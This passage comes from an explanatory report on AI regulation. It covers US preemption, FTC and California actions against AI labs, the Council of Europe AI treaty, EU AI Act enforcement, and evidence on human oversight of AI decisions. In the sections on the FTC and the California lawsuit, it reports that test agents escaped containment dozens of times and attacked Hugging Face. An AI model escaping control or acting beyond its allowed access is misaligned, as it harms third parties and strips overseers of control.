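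Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.

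Which state laws are suspended would depend heavily on the word "development". SB 53 and RAISE regulate how companies build and test models, so they would probably be suspended. SB 243 regulates a finished product and might survive. For three years, parents could sue over a chatbot, but no state could require its developer to publish a safety framework. Congress could put an equivalent duty in the federal law.

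Companies reasonably complain about having to follow 50 different state laws, but SB 53 and RAISE are poor examples of the problem. New York copied much of California's law, and a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. Both laws exempt small companies from most requirements. The complaint is stronger for state rules on matters like hiring, which affect many more businesses.

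Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm gains could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the differences between states. A federal standard could be a ban, like the one Sanders and Casar propose, which has not passed.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In the meantime, the main federal constraint on developers is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation it began that summer. The commission reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios also reported that people at other AI companies had received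 similar demands.

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It might be deceptive for a company to tell customers that it tests models in a sealed environment when it knows the environment isn't fully sealed. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The unfairness test could apply to a developer that had promised nothing, but the FTC would have to identify the consumers and the injury.

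The FTC's powers are also limited. It usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It has to obtain an order first, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. The order itself could require a developer to have independent checks of its security for 20 years, as FTC orders have done to other technology companies. Anthropic has said that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

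Trump's executive order also told the FTC to explain when federal law on deception overrides state AI laws. This creates some tension, because the administration is relying on the same agency to override state laws and to investigate the companies those laws cover.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state's civil code lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or obstructs a considerable number of people at once. Neither law mentions AI, and the complaint does not name SB 53 as a basis.

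The first claim depends partly on what OpenAI told the public. Bonta alleges that the company assured people it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. To show that statements were fraudulent under this law, the state has to prove that they were likely to deceive the public, but not that any particular customer relied on them.

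This is how a voluntary commitment can gain legal force without an AI law. The drawback is that a company can reduce its risk by promising less. SB 53 limits that option by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but they can still word it cautiously.

For the nuisance claim, which doesn't depend on promises, Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and so put anyone who uses an internet-connected computer at risk of attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. Local governments won a case against companies that promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful, and the companies later settled for $305 million.

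Lead paint, however, was already in thousands of homes, whereas most Californians have not suffered harm from OpenAI's agents. The court will have to decide whether a risk of future attacks is enough. The state's case is stronger on knowledge, because a company that has lost control of its agents dozens of times and continues the same kind of test can't easily argue that the next escape was unforeseeable.

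According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. The company says it takes the problem seriously and will keep sharing information with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges in his complaint that it answered subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

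The cost to OpenAI depends on how a judge counts violations, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the maximum would be $200,000. If the judge counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californians who saw it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Neither figure is a forecast, because judges have wide discretion over both the count and the amount.

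The injunction may matter more than the money, because a judge could order OpenAI to contain and monitor its experimental models, which SB 53 does not directly require. The order would bind only OpenAI, but Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of the July attack. To cover them too, Bonta would have to sue each company separately, or the legislature would have to add the duty to SB 53.

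## What must governments and regulators do?

Most AI laws in force bind companies. The Framework Convention on AI, a treaty from the Council of Europe, would bind governments, but it is not yet in force because only the EU has ratified it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The EU's own AI Act already requires member countries to name authorities to enforce it, and many missed the deadline.

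### What the treaty requires

The table lists the main duties in the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) adopted in May 2024. A "party" is a state that has ratified the treaty, or the EU.

| Articles | What each party must do | How much room the wording leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Keep AI consistent with human rights; protect courts, elections and public debate | Creates no new human rights; parties "seek to ensure" that AI does not undermine democracy |
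| 7 to 12 | Have measures for dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, and reliability | Each party acts in a way that suits its own legal system |
| 14 | Make remedies available for human rights violations; let people complain to an authority | Only where the party's international obligations already require a remedy |
| 15 | Give procedural safeguards to people whom AI seriously affects; tell people when they are dealing with AI | Each party decides which effects are serious |
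| 16 | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks; consider bans | Each party decides which uses are unacceptable |
| 24 | Report on its measures within two years, then periodically | The parties agree on the format together |
| 26 | Have independent oversight with enough powers, expertise and resources | No minimum staff or budget |

Most of these are duties to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a state can meet them with existing laws, and sometimes with non-binding guidance. A country with sound laws on privacy and discrimination might therefore ratify without changing much. Some flexibility is sensible in a treaty meant for very different legal systems, but it makes ratification alone weak evidence of how well a country protects people.

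If the hospital with the AI scan reader were public, the state would have to make sure that somebody documents how the system works and that the patient can get enough information to contest a decision based on it. The patient could also complain to an authority, a procedure the OECD's principles did not ask anyone to set up. But the state's duties cover only systems that may significantly affect human rights, and a government could argue that an occasional wrong diagnosis is only a medical error.

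The explanatory report is more specific about human control. It recommends that people review important decisions, that systems have built-in limits they cannot override, and that human overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority". This advice would suit AGI, which the treaty never mentions. However, the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a state could ratify the treaty and ignore the advice.

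The clause on bans is also limited, because it only requires a party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considered banning social scoring and decided against it would arguably have complied. The clause concerns uses of AI, so it would not oblige a party to consider a ban on developing superintelligence, such as the one Sanders and Casar propose.

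Nobody can fine a government for breaking the treaty. A conference of the parties can make recommendations and help settle disputes, and any party can leave with about three months' notice. The European Court of Human Rights may partly make up for this weak enforcement. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the court regularly draws on other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and argues that the AI treaty's principles could guide it. That might help a patient in Norway who sued over discrimination, but not one in Japan or the United States, where the court has no jurisdiction.

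### Which companies does it cover?

The treaty applies fully to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each state must either apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

Norway chose to apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine chose to take other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but Ukraine's declaration does not name any. If a public and a private hospital in Kyiv bought the same AI scan reader, it would make the same errors in both, but Ukraine would have to apply the full treaty only at the public one. It would still have to address the risks at the private hospital, though the explanatory report lets it do so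 through voluntary measures.

Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, because under either one the state has a binding duty to deal with the risks. She is right about that duty, but Ukraine's declaration does not specify what companies should do or what patients can demand.

The first drafts were stricter. They covered both public and private actors, and gave individuals the right to see relevant records and to have a person review a decision. The negotiators dropped all of this in July 2023, although the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe had always wanted private companies included. Critics blamed the United States, which took part in the talks without being a member of the Council of Europe. Stoyanova notes that this is hard to check because the Council keeps governments' negotiating positions secret. If the concessions were meant to win over the United States,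 they have achieved little so far, since it signed the treaty on the first day but has not ratified it.

### Defence, security and research

The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes defence from the organisation's remit. Parties also need not apply the treaty to work that protects their national security, though such work must still respect international law. The treaty does cover ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. The security exemption applies regardless of who does the work, so a private developer under contract with an intelligence agency could benefit from it. The treaty does not define "national security", so governments can interpret it broadly.

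The treaty's research exemption is narrower than the EU AI Act's. It covers systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Under the AI Act, OpenAI can argue that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was not a test "in real world conditions", because nobody intended to run one. Intention matters less under the treaty, since a poorly contained test could interfere with people's privacy even if nobody meant it to. But the duty to respond would fall on the US government, and only if it ratified the treaty.

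Federal countries can limit their obligations further through the treaty's only permitted reservation. On matters under state or provincial authority, the federal government then only has to inform the states or provinces of the treaty's provisions and encourage them to act. If the United States ratified with this reservation, the federal government might have to encourage states to pass AI laws, even under an administration that wants to override such laws.

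### HUDERIA, step by step

Article 16 requires parties to manage risks but does not give them a procedure. The Council of Europe offers one called HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Public bodies and companies can both use it, and neither has to. As the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) describes it, the method has four elements. For the scan reader, they would work roughly like this:

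1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The hospital describes what the system is for, whom it affects, how the developer built it and how staff will use it. It then sorts the system by risk. If the likely effects are trivial, the assessment can end here. If the system is incompatible with human rights, the hospital does not use it.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The hospital consults people whom the system may affect, especially those most at risk or with least influence. Its staff also consider what their own backgrounds may cause them to overlook.
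3. **Risk and impact assessment.** For each possible harm, the hospital estimates its scale (how serious it is), its scope (how many people it affects and for how long), its probability, and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The hospital decides which harms to tackle first and how, and arranges remedies where appropriate. It reviews the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

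The first element includes "zero questions" about whether to use AI at all. The hospital would ask whether its existing process does the job better, whether the data represent its patients well enough, and whether it has the staff to manage the risks. These are good questions to ask before buying a system, because a hospital that has paid for one has a reason to find its risks acceptable.

HUDERIA does not prescribe a way to combine the four estimates, and the method chosen can change which harm ranks first. Suppose the hospital scores each harm from 1 to 5 on scale, scope, irreversibility and probability. Missed cancers score 5, 1, 5 and 1 in that order, and false alarms score 2, 4, 2 and 4. Multiplying the scores gives 25 for missed cancers and 64 for false alarms, so the hospital would deal with false alarms first. If it ranked harms by their highest single score, missed cancers would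 come first.

The Council of Europe suggests that a formula may account for both grave harms that affect few people and lesser harms that affect many, but does not settle how to rank them. It leaves the final method to the authorities or the project team. A team that wanted to install the machine could choose the formula that made it look safest, and a regulator could prevent this only by fixing the formula in advance.

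HUDERIA was also incomplete when the Council of Europe published it in April 2026. The guidance on dividing responsibilities and the detailed questions for consulting affected people were still to come. Hospitals would probably need the most help with the consultation, since few have experience asking patients about software.

### Is the treaty in force?

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 21 signatories and one ratification.

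The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three required from member states. Of the 21 signatories, 15 are member states, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed in its own name. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, it would not start until 1 April 2027. Switzerland is discussing ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026).

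Some websites wrongly report that the Council of Europe's AI treaty took effect in 2025. A later update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives the date as 1 November 2025, following ratifications by Britain, France and Norway. But the treaty database lists no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed the treaty.

The treaty may change little for companies in the EU when it takes effect. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to them by enforcing the AI Act, whose duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027 or August 2028. The treaty could therefore be in force for more than a year before those duties, the EU's main protection for the hospital's patient, apply.

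### Have EU countries named their regulators?

The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority investigates AI systems and enforces the rules on them, including the bans. A notifying authority approves and monitors the organisations that certify high-risk systems before sale. The AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models.

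Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine countries that had named both authorities, 12 that had named one or had plans under way, and six that had named none.

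These delays matter most for the bans, which have applied since February 2025. If an employer in one of those six countries had illegally used emotion recognition on someone, that person would have had no AI regulator to complain to. The delay to the high-risk rules gives governments more time to prepare, but also reduces the pressure on them to hurry.

Naming an authority is also easier than staffing it. Ireland was among the few countries that declared themselves ready in September 2025, with about 15 authorities, according to Euronews (2025). Dividing the work this way lets a medical regulator judge medical AI and a financial regulator judge AI used in lending, but each authority needs people who understand AI, who are scarce and expensive. A small country might do better with a single technical team that all its regulators could share.

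### Staff, money and access

If the AI Office split its 40 safety staff equally among ten developers, it would have four people for each. That may be enough to read safety reports carefully, but probably not to repeat the tests behind them.

National authorities will have far more systems to cover. Suppose a country has 1,500 high-risk systems and 20 inspectors, who each work 200 days a year. If a thorough inspection takes one inspector 40 days, the team can inspect 100 systems a year. Inspecting them all would take 15 years, and developers would have replaced most of them by then. Inspectors therefore have to choose their targets, and using complaints from the public is one of the cheapest ways to choose.

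Good tests also cost money. To find out whether the scan reader makes more errors on one ethnic group, a regulator needs scans for which doctors have already established the right answer. If the true error rates are 2 percent in one group and 6 percent in another, a test on 100 scans from each would find about two errors and six, a gap that could easily be chance. With 2,000 scans from each group, it would find about 40 errors and 120, which is convincing. Somebody has to collect those 4,000 scans, pay doctors to check them and keep them secret from developers.

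Regulators also need legal access to AI systems. Under the AI Act, national authorities will be able to demand a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks prove insufficient. If a system learned from data, regulators can learn little about its behaviour from the code alone, so the power to run tests is more useful. Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute has the skills to test advanced models, but developers can decline its help.

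### How independent must a regulator be?

Article 26 of the treaty requires oversight bodies to work "independently and impartially". According to the explanatory report, this means enough distance from the people the body oversees, and the body can be part of a government department. The AI Act also requires authorities to act independently but, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, lets countries appoint any kind of public body.

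A health ministry that runs public hospitals would understand the scan reader well, but it would have a reason to overlook harm to patients, because a finding of harm would embarrass the ministry. A data protection authority would have less reason to overlook such harm but would know less about tumours. Giving the authority the final decision, with medical experts to advise it, would reduce both problems.

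Japan, which has signed the treaty, would face this question if it ratified. The prime minister leads the country's AI headquarters, whose main task is to promote AI, so the headquarters would be a poor choice of independent overseer. Japan could name its privacy regulator instead, since the treaty allows parties to use existing bodies.

### Measuring what governments have done

Governments both regulate and use AI, so a fair measure has to cover both roles. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) try to do this in the second edition of the *Global Index on Responsible AI*, which is based on human rights. They score countries in five areas: inclusion and diversity, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and AI in public services. In each area they look at government policy, the work of civil society organisations, and wider conditions such as the rule of law.

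The policy part covers 17 topics, including human oversight, impact assessments, access to remedies and public procurement. For each topic, researchers look separately for policy frameworks, such as laws, and for government initiatives that implement them. They then subtract a penalty if the government itself uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. The penalty is the best feature of the design because without it, a government could earn a high score for its published policies while using AI to violate its citizens' rights.

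The index is less useful for judging regulators because none of its indicators measures a regulator's staff or budget. An authority with two employees could score much the same as one with 200. The wider conditions it measures include the price of devices, the share of low-carbon energy and how peaceful a country is. These affect people's lives, but a country can do well on them without doing anything about AI. Adeleke and colleagues derive their indicators from UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, but they have none for its section on health, which the hospital's patient would look at first.

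UNESCO published its Readiness Assessment Methodology in 2023 to help governments carry out the recommendation. UNESCO works with a government and local experts to review the country's laws, society and culture, economy, science and education, and technical infrastructure, then a report recommends next steps. Working with officials can give the assessors information that outsiders would struggle to get, but it also gives them a reason to be tactful. Governments don't have to follow the report's advice.

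Neither tool replaces figures on each authority's staff, budget and completed inspections. EU countries already have to report to the Commission every two years on whether their AI authorities have enough money and staff. If the Commission published those reports in a common format, outsiders could compare what a country promises with what it spends to keep those promises.

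## Does human oversight protect the people affected by AI decisions?

Regulators can inspect only a small share of the AI systems in use, so lawmakers rely mostly on people inside hospitals, banks and public offices to catch mistakes. The EU's oversight duties are among the most detailed. They assume that reviewers will notice when an AI system's output is wrong, but experiments show that people often don't. Review can even add errors, as in the example of the hospital doctors who could override the scan reader.

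### Four duties in the AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can "effectively" oversee it. The overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The developer must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

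Systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from street cameras, need a stronger check. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. But the second check adds little if the same blurred photograph misleads them both. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where somebody could lose their liberty because of a false match.

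The deployer chooses the overseers, who need "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer must stop using a system it has reason to think is dangerous, and must keep the system's logs for at least six months. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the division of responsibility for automation bias between developers and deployers as asymmetric. Article 14 makes developers responsible for awareness of the bias, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. This is a weakness because the deployer decides how many cases each reviewer gets and whether managers complain when reviewers overrule the machine.

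Some deployers must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The European Commission's *Article 27* lists six things to describe:

1. the process in which they will use the system
2. how long and how often they will use it
3. which groups of people it is likely to affect
4. what harm it could do to them
5. how people will oversee it
6. what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

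The deployer sends the results to the national authority but doesn't need the authority's approval. The deployer has to describe its human oversight without having to show that the oversight works.

The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people seriously affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it.

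The table compares how these rules and an older GDPR rule would apply to the hospital's scan reader and to a system that helps a public office decide who gets benefits.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Scan reader | Benefits system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14: design for oversight | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 26: competent overseers | Deployer | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 27: rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | No | Yes |
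| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Deployer | No | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22: limits on automated decisions | Whoever decides how to use the personal data | Only if no person is meaningfully involved | Only if no person is meaningfully involved |

Articles 27 and 86 don't protect the hospital's patient because they cover only the sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act. That list includes public benefits but not the scan reader, which is high-risk because it is a medical device. The deployer's duty to tell people that AI helped make a decision about them is also limited to the listed uses. Unless another law requires the hospital to tell patients, they might never learn that a machine read the scan.

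The EU has postponed most of these duties. Under the timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 is not postponed, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet, so a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk and that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027.

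### The Uber fine

Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* explains that Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a general right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

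In August 2026 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €824.99 million under this article and a related duty to inform people. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators (*Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software had suspended drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. The regulator found that the software had also permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low.

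Uber has appealed. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company denied ever automating permanent deactivations and called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

If the fine survives the appeal, it will show that ignoring a duty to involve people can be expensive, although the earliest of these drivers waited eight years for the fine. The case was also relatively easy, because the Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* by CNIL, its French counterpart. A company that paid someone to approve every decision without reviewing it would be harder to catch, because it could say that the decisions weren't solely automated.

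In draft guidance in 2025, the Dutch regulator said that rubber-stamping an algorithm's decisions doesn't count as human review. Reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when they should, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Investigators could start by checking how long reviewers spend on each decision. Someone who approves 600 decisions in an eight-hour day averages at most 48 seconds on each. EU privacy regulators could look for such patterns in 2027, when they plan joint enforcement on automated decisions in recruitment, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

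In a separate package of changes to EU data law, the Commission proposed replacing Article 22's ban, which has limited exceptions, with a looser rule, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that a draft compromise between member states later dropped the proposal.

### What makes control "meaningful"?

People who want human oversight to be more than a formality often ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase that became common in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to human reasons, and the tracing condition if its behaviour leads back to a person who understood it, could influence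 it and can therefore be held responsible.

Suppose a woman's income jumps for one month because her employer pays overdue wages, and the benefits system proposes to stop her payments. A caseworker would see the one-off payment as a reason to continue them. If the system can't take that reason into account and the caseworker can't change the result, the arrangement fails on tracking. If the caseworker can change the result but nobody has explained how the system treats overdue wages, the arrangement fails on tracing. It would then be unfair to blame the caseworker for missing the error, though managers might do so anyway because the caseworker formally made the decision.

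Both conditions require more than a person somewhere in the process, and both are hard for a regulator to check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional tests can't easily assess compliance with Article 14, because it depends partly on what overseers understand and whether they remain aware of their own bias. An inspector can quickly confirm that an override button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether anybody uses it well.

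### How well do reviewers catch errors?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies assumed that people can do this effectively, but Green concluded from the available experiments that they mostly can't. He also argued that such policies make things worse by giving false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a human will check it, then blame that human when the algorithm fails.

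In one of those experiments, in 2019, Green and Yiling Chen gave people case files on defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. People who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also used the score unevenly, raising their risk estimates for black defendants and lowering them for white ones. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so judges might do better.

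A larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update from October, includes many more results and finds the same pattern.

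| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The figures are differences in average performance, measured in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. This is good news for a benefits office that has relied on caseworkers alone. The second row, which shows what a human reviewer adds to an AI system, is less encouraging. It is based on less data, since only 171 of the 2026 results include the AI working alone. The results also vary enormously, and more than 90 percent of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. A hospital therefore can't use the average to tell whether its own doctors will help.

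The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. The effect of effort is a concern for anyone designing forms. If a caseworker can accept a recommendation with one click but has to write three paragraphs to reject it, the office will get fewer rejections whether or not the recommendations are right.

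Oversight also depends on how accurate reviewers expect the system to be. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how reviewers behave when they overrate the source of a draft. The drafts contained errors 30 percent of the time. When the instructions gave this figure, reviewers checked the records at least once in all 40 reviews. When the instructions gave it as 3 percent, reviewers made no such checks in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in nine cases. Reviewers corrected the error whenever they looked up a line that exposed it. The task was checking figures in short briefs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people reading scans. But a vendor that exaggerates its system's accuracy could plausibly weaken oversight as well as mislead the buyer.

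The best recent result for human reviewers comes from a legal task. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied how people check requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who never responded to a lawsuit. People working alone were less accurate than the AI assistant on every legal requirement, but with its help they were more accurate than it on most requirements and caught the majority of its mistakes. This may be because each requirement is a narrow question that a reviewer can check against the documents, whereas a doctor who disagrees with an AI's reading of a faint shadow has nothing as definite to check.

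### When review adds errors

Whether human review reduces errors depends on how often reviewers correct wrong decisions and how often they overturn right ones. In a hypothetical example, a benefits system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and caseworkers review every decision. They correct 40 percent of the wrong decisions, which removes 200 errors, but they also overturn 3 percent of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285. This leaves 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than without review.

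The caseworkers in this example aren't careless, since they leave 97 percent of the right decisions alone. The problem is that there are 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overrulings affects many people. If e is the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct, and f the share of right decisions that they overturn, review reduces errors only if:

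c × e > f × (1 − e)

Here the left side is 0.02 and the right side 0.0285. Several changes would reverse the result.

| Change | Errors removed | Errors added | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Reviewers correct 60 percent of wrong decisions | 300 | 285 | 485 |
| Reviewers overturn 2 percent of right decisions | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| The system starts with 1,000 wrong decisions | 400 | 270 | 870 |
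| Reviewers see only 2,000 doubtful cases, which include 400 of the 500 errors | 160 | 48 | 388 |

The third change makes review look better only by making the system worse. Improving the system has the opposite effect. If a new version got only 100 decisions wrong and the reviewers' rates stayed the same, the reviewers would correct 40 errors and add 297. A law that requires people to review every decision could therefore do more harm as AI improves, unless the reviewers improve too.

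Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases gives the best result in the table with a fifth of the work, but somebody has to identify those cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that even with competent reviewers, oversight depends partly on which outputs they see. If the system sends them only its low-confidence cases, they will never see the errors it makes with high confidence.

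*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. It simulates food-aid payments in the United States, with AI flagging likely payment errors and staff correcting them. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their accuracy target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 did if staff also did ordinary reviews. Flagging all of those errors without ordinary reviews raised the number to only 21. These results depend on assumed success rates, but they have a general explanation, which is that ordinary reviews can find the kinds of error the AI never flags.

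Counting errors also gives each one the same weight, though they are rarely equally serious. If the 200 errors that caseworkers fix would have left families without money for food, and the 285 they add are small overpayments, most people would accept the extra 85. With these numbers, review does more good than harm if the errors it removes are, on average, at least 1.43 times as serious as those it adds.

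### Dignity, appeals and accountability

Some defenders of human review would say that people are entitled to have somebody consider their circumstances before they lose their income, regardless of error counts. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator that fined Uber, objected to a computer deciding alone on matters with "major consequences for you" (quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Her objection would stand even if the software had been right about every driver.

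This is a good argument for reviewing cases attentively, but a reviewer can't give a case much attention in 48 seconds. Green likewise told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). People who received one of the 85 extra wrong decisions might also doubt that the process respected them.

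Appeals provide more of the protection that human oversight is meant to give. Suppose the benefits office drops its automatic review, and 300 people appeal, 200 of whom received a wrong decision. A caseworker with time to talk to each of them corrects 160 of those decisions and wrongly changes five of the 100 that were correct. The number of wrong decisions falls from 500 to 345, after 300 reviews instead of 10,000. Appeals do better here because claimants supply information that neither the system nor a hurried reviewer had.

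However, 300 of the wrong decisions in this example never reach the caseworker. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their own favour, and some people who lost money will not know that they could appeal or what went wrong. Explanations can help those who lost money. The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. The woman with overdue wages would know what to dispute if she were told "Your income exceeded the limit in March", but not if she were told "the system took your financial circumstances into account".

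Human review can also make someone answerable for a decision, since a court can question a caseworker but not a model. Whether that helps depends on whether the tracing condition is met, because an overseer without training or power is more of a scapegoat than a responsible person. Green would instead hold the institution responsible. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would have a say before the system was used. Article 27 partly matches this proposal, and lawmakers could bring it closer by requiring deployers to report both rates for their reviewers.

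Deployers could measure those rates by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewers' normal work. If a hospital planted 200 wrong readings and its doctors caught 80, it could estimate their true detection rate at roughly 33 to 47 percent. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so this estimate would probably be too high. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs its own testing, though it doesn't specify planted cases. It lists automation bias, workload, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps among the ways review can fail.

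A deployer that knows why its reviewers fail can often help them do better. It can make rejecting a recommendation as easy as accepting it, tell reviewers the real error rate, or ask them to record their own view before they see the machine's. Recording a view first takes longer, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes the underlying trade-off between relying too much on automation and doing everything oneself. Not every aid helps. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged an AI system's answers, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and finds that it was difficult to give them useful assistance.

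### One supervisor, many agents

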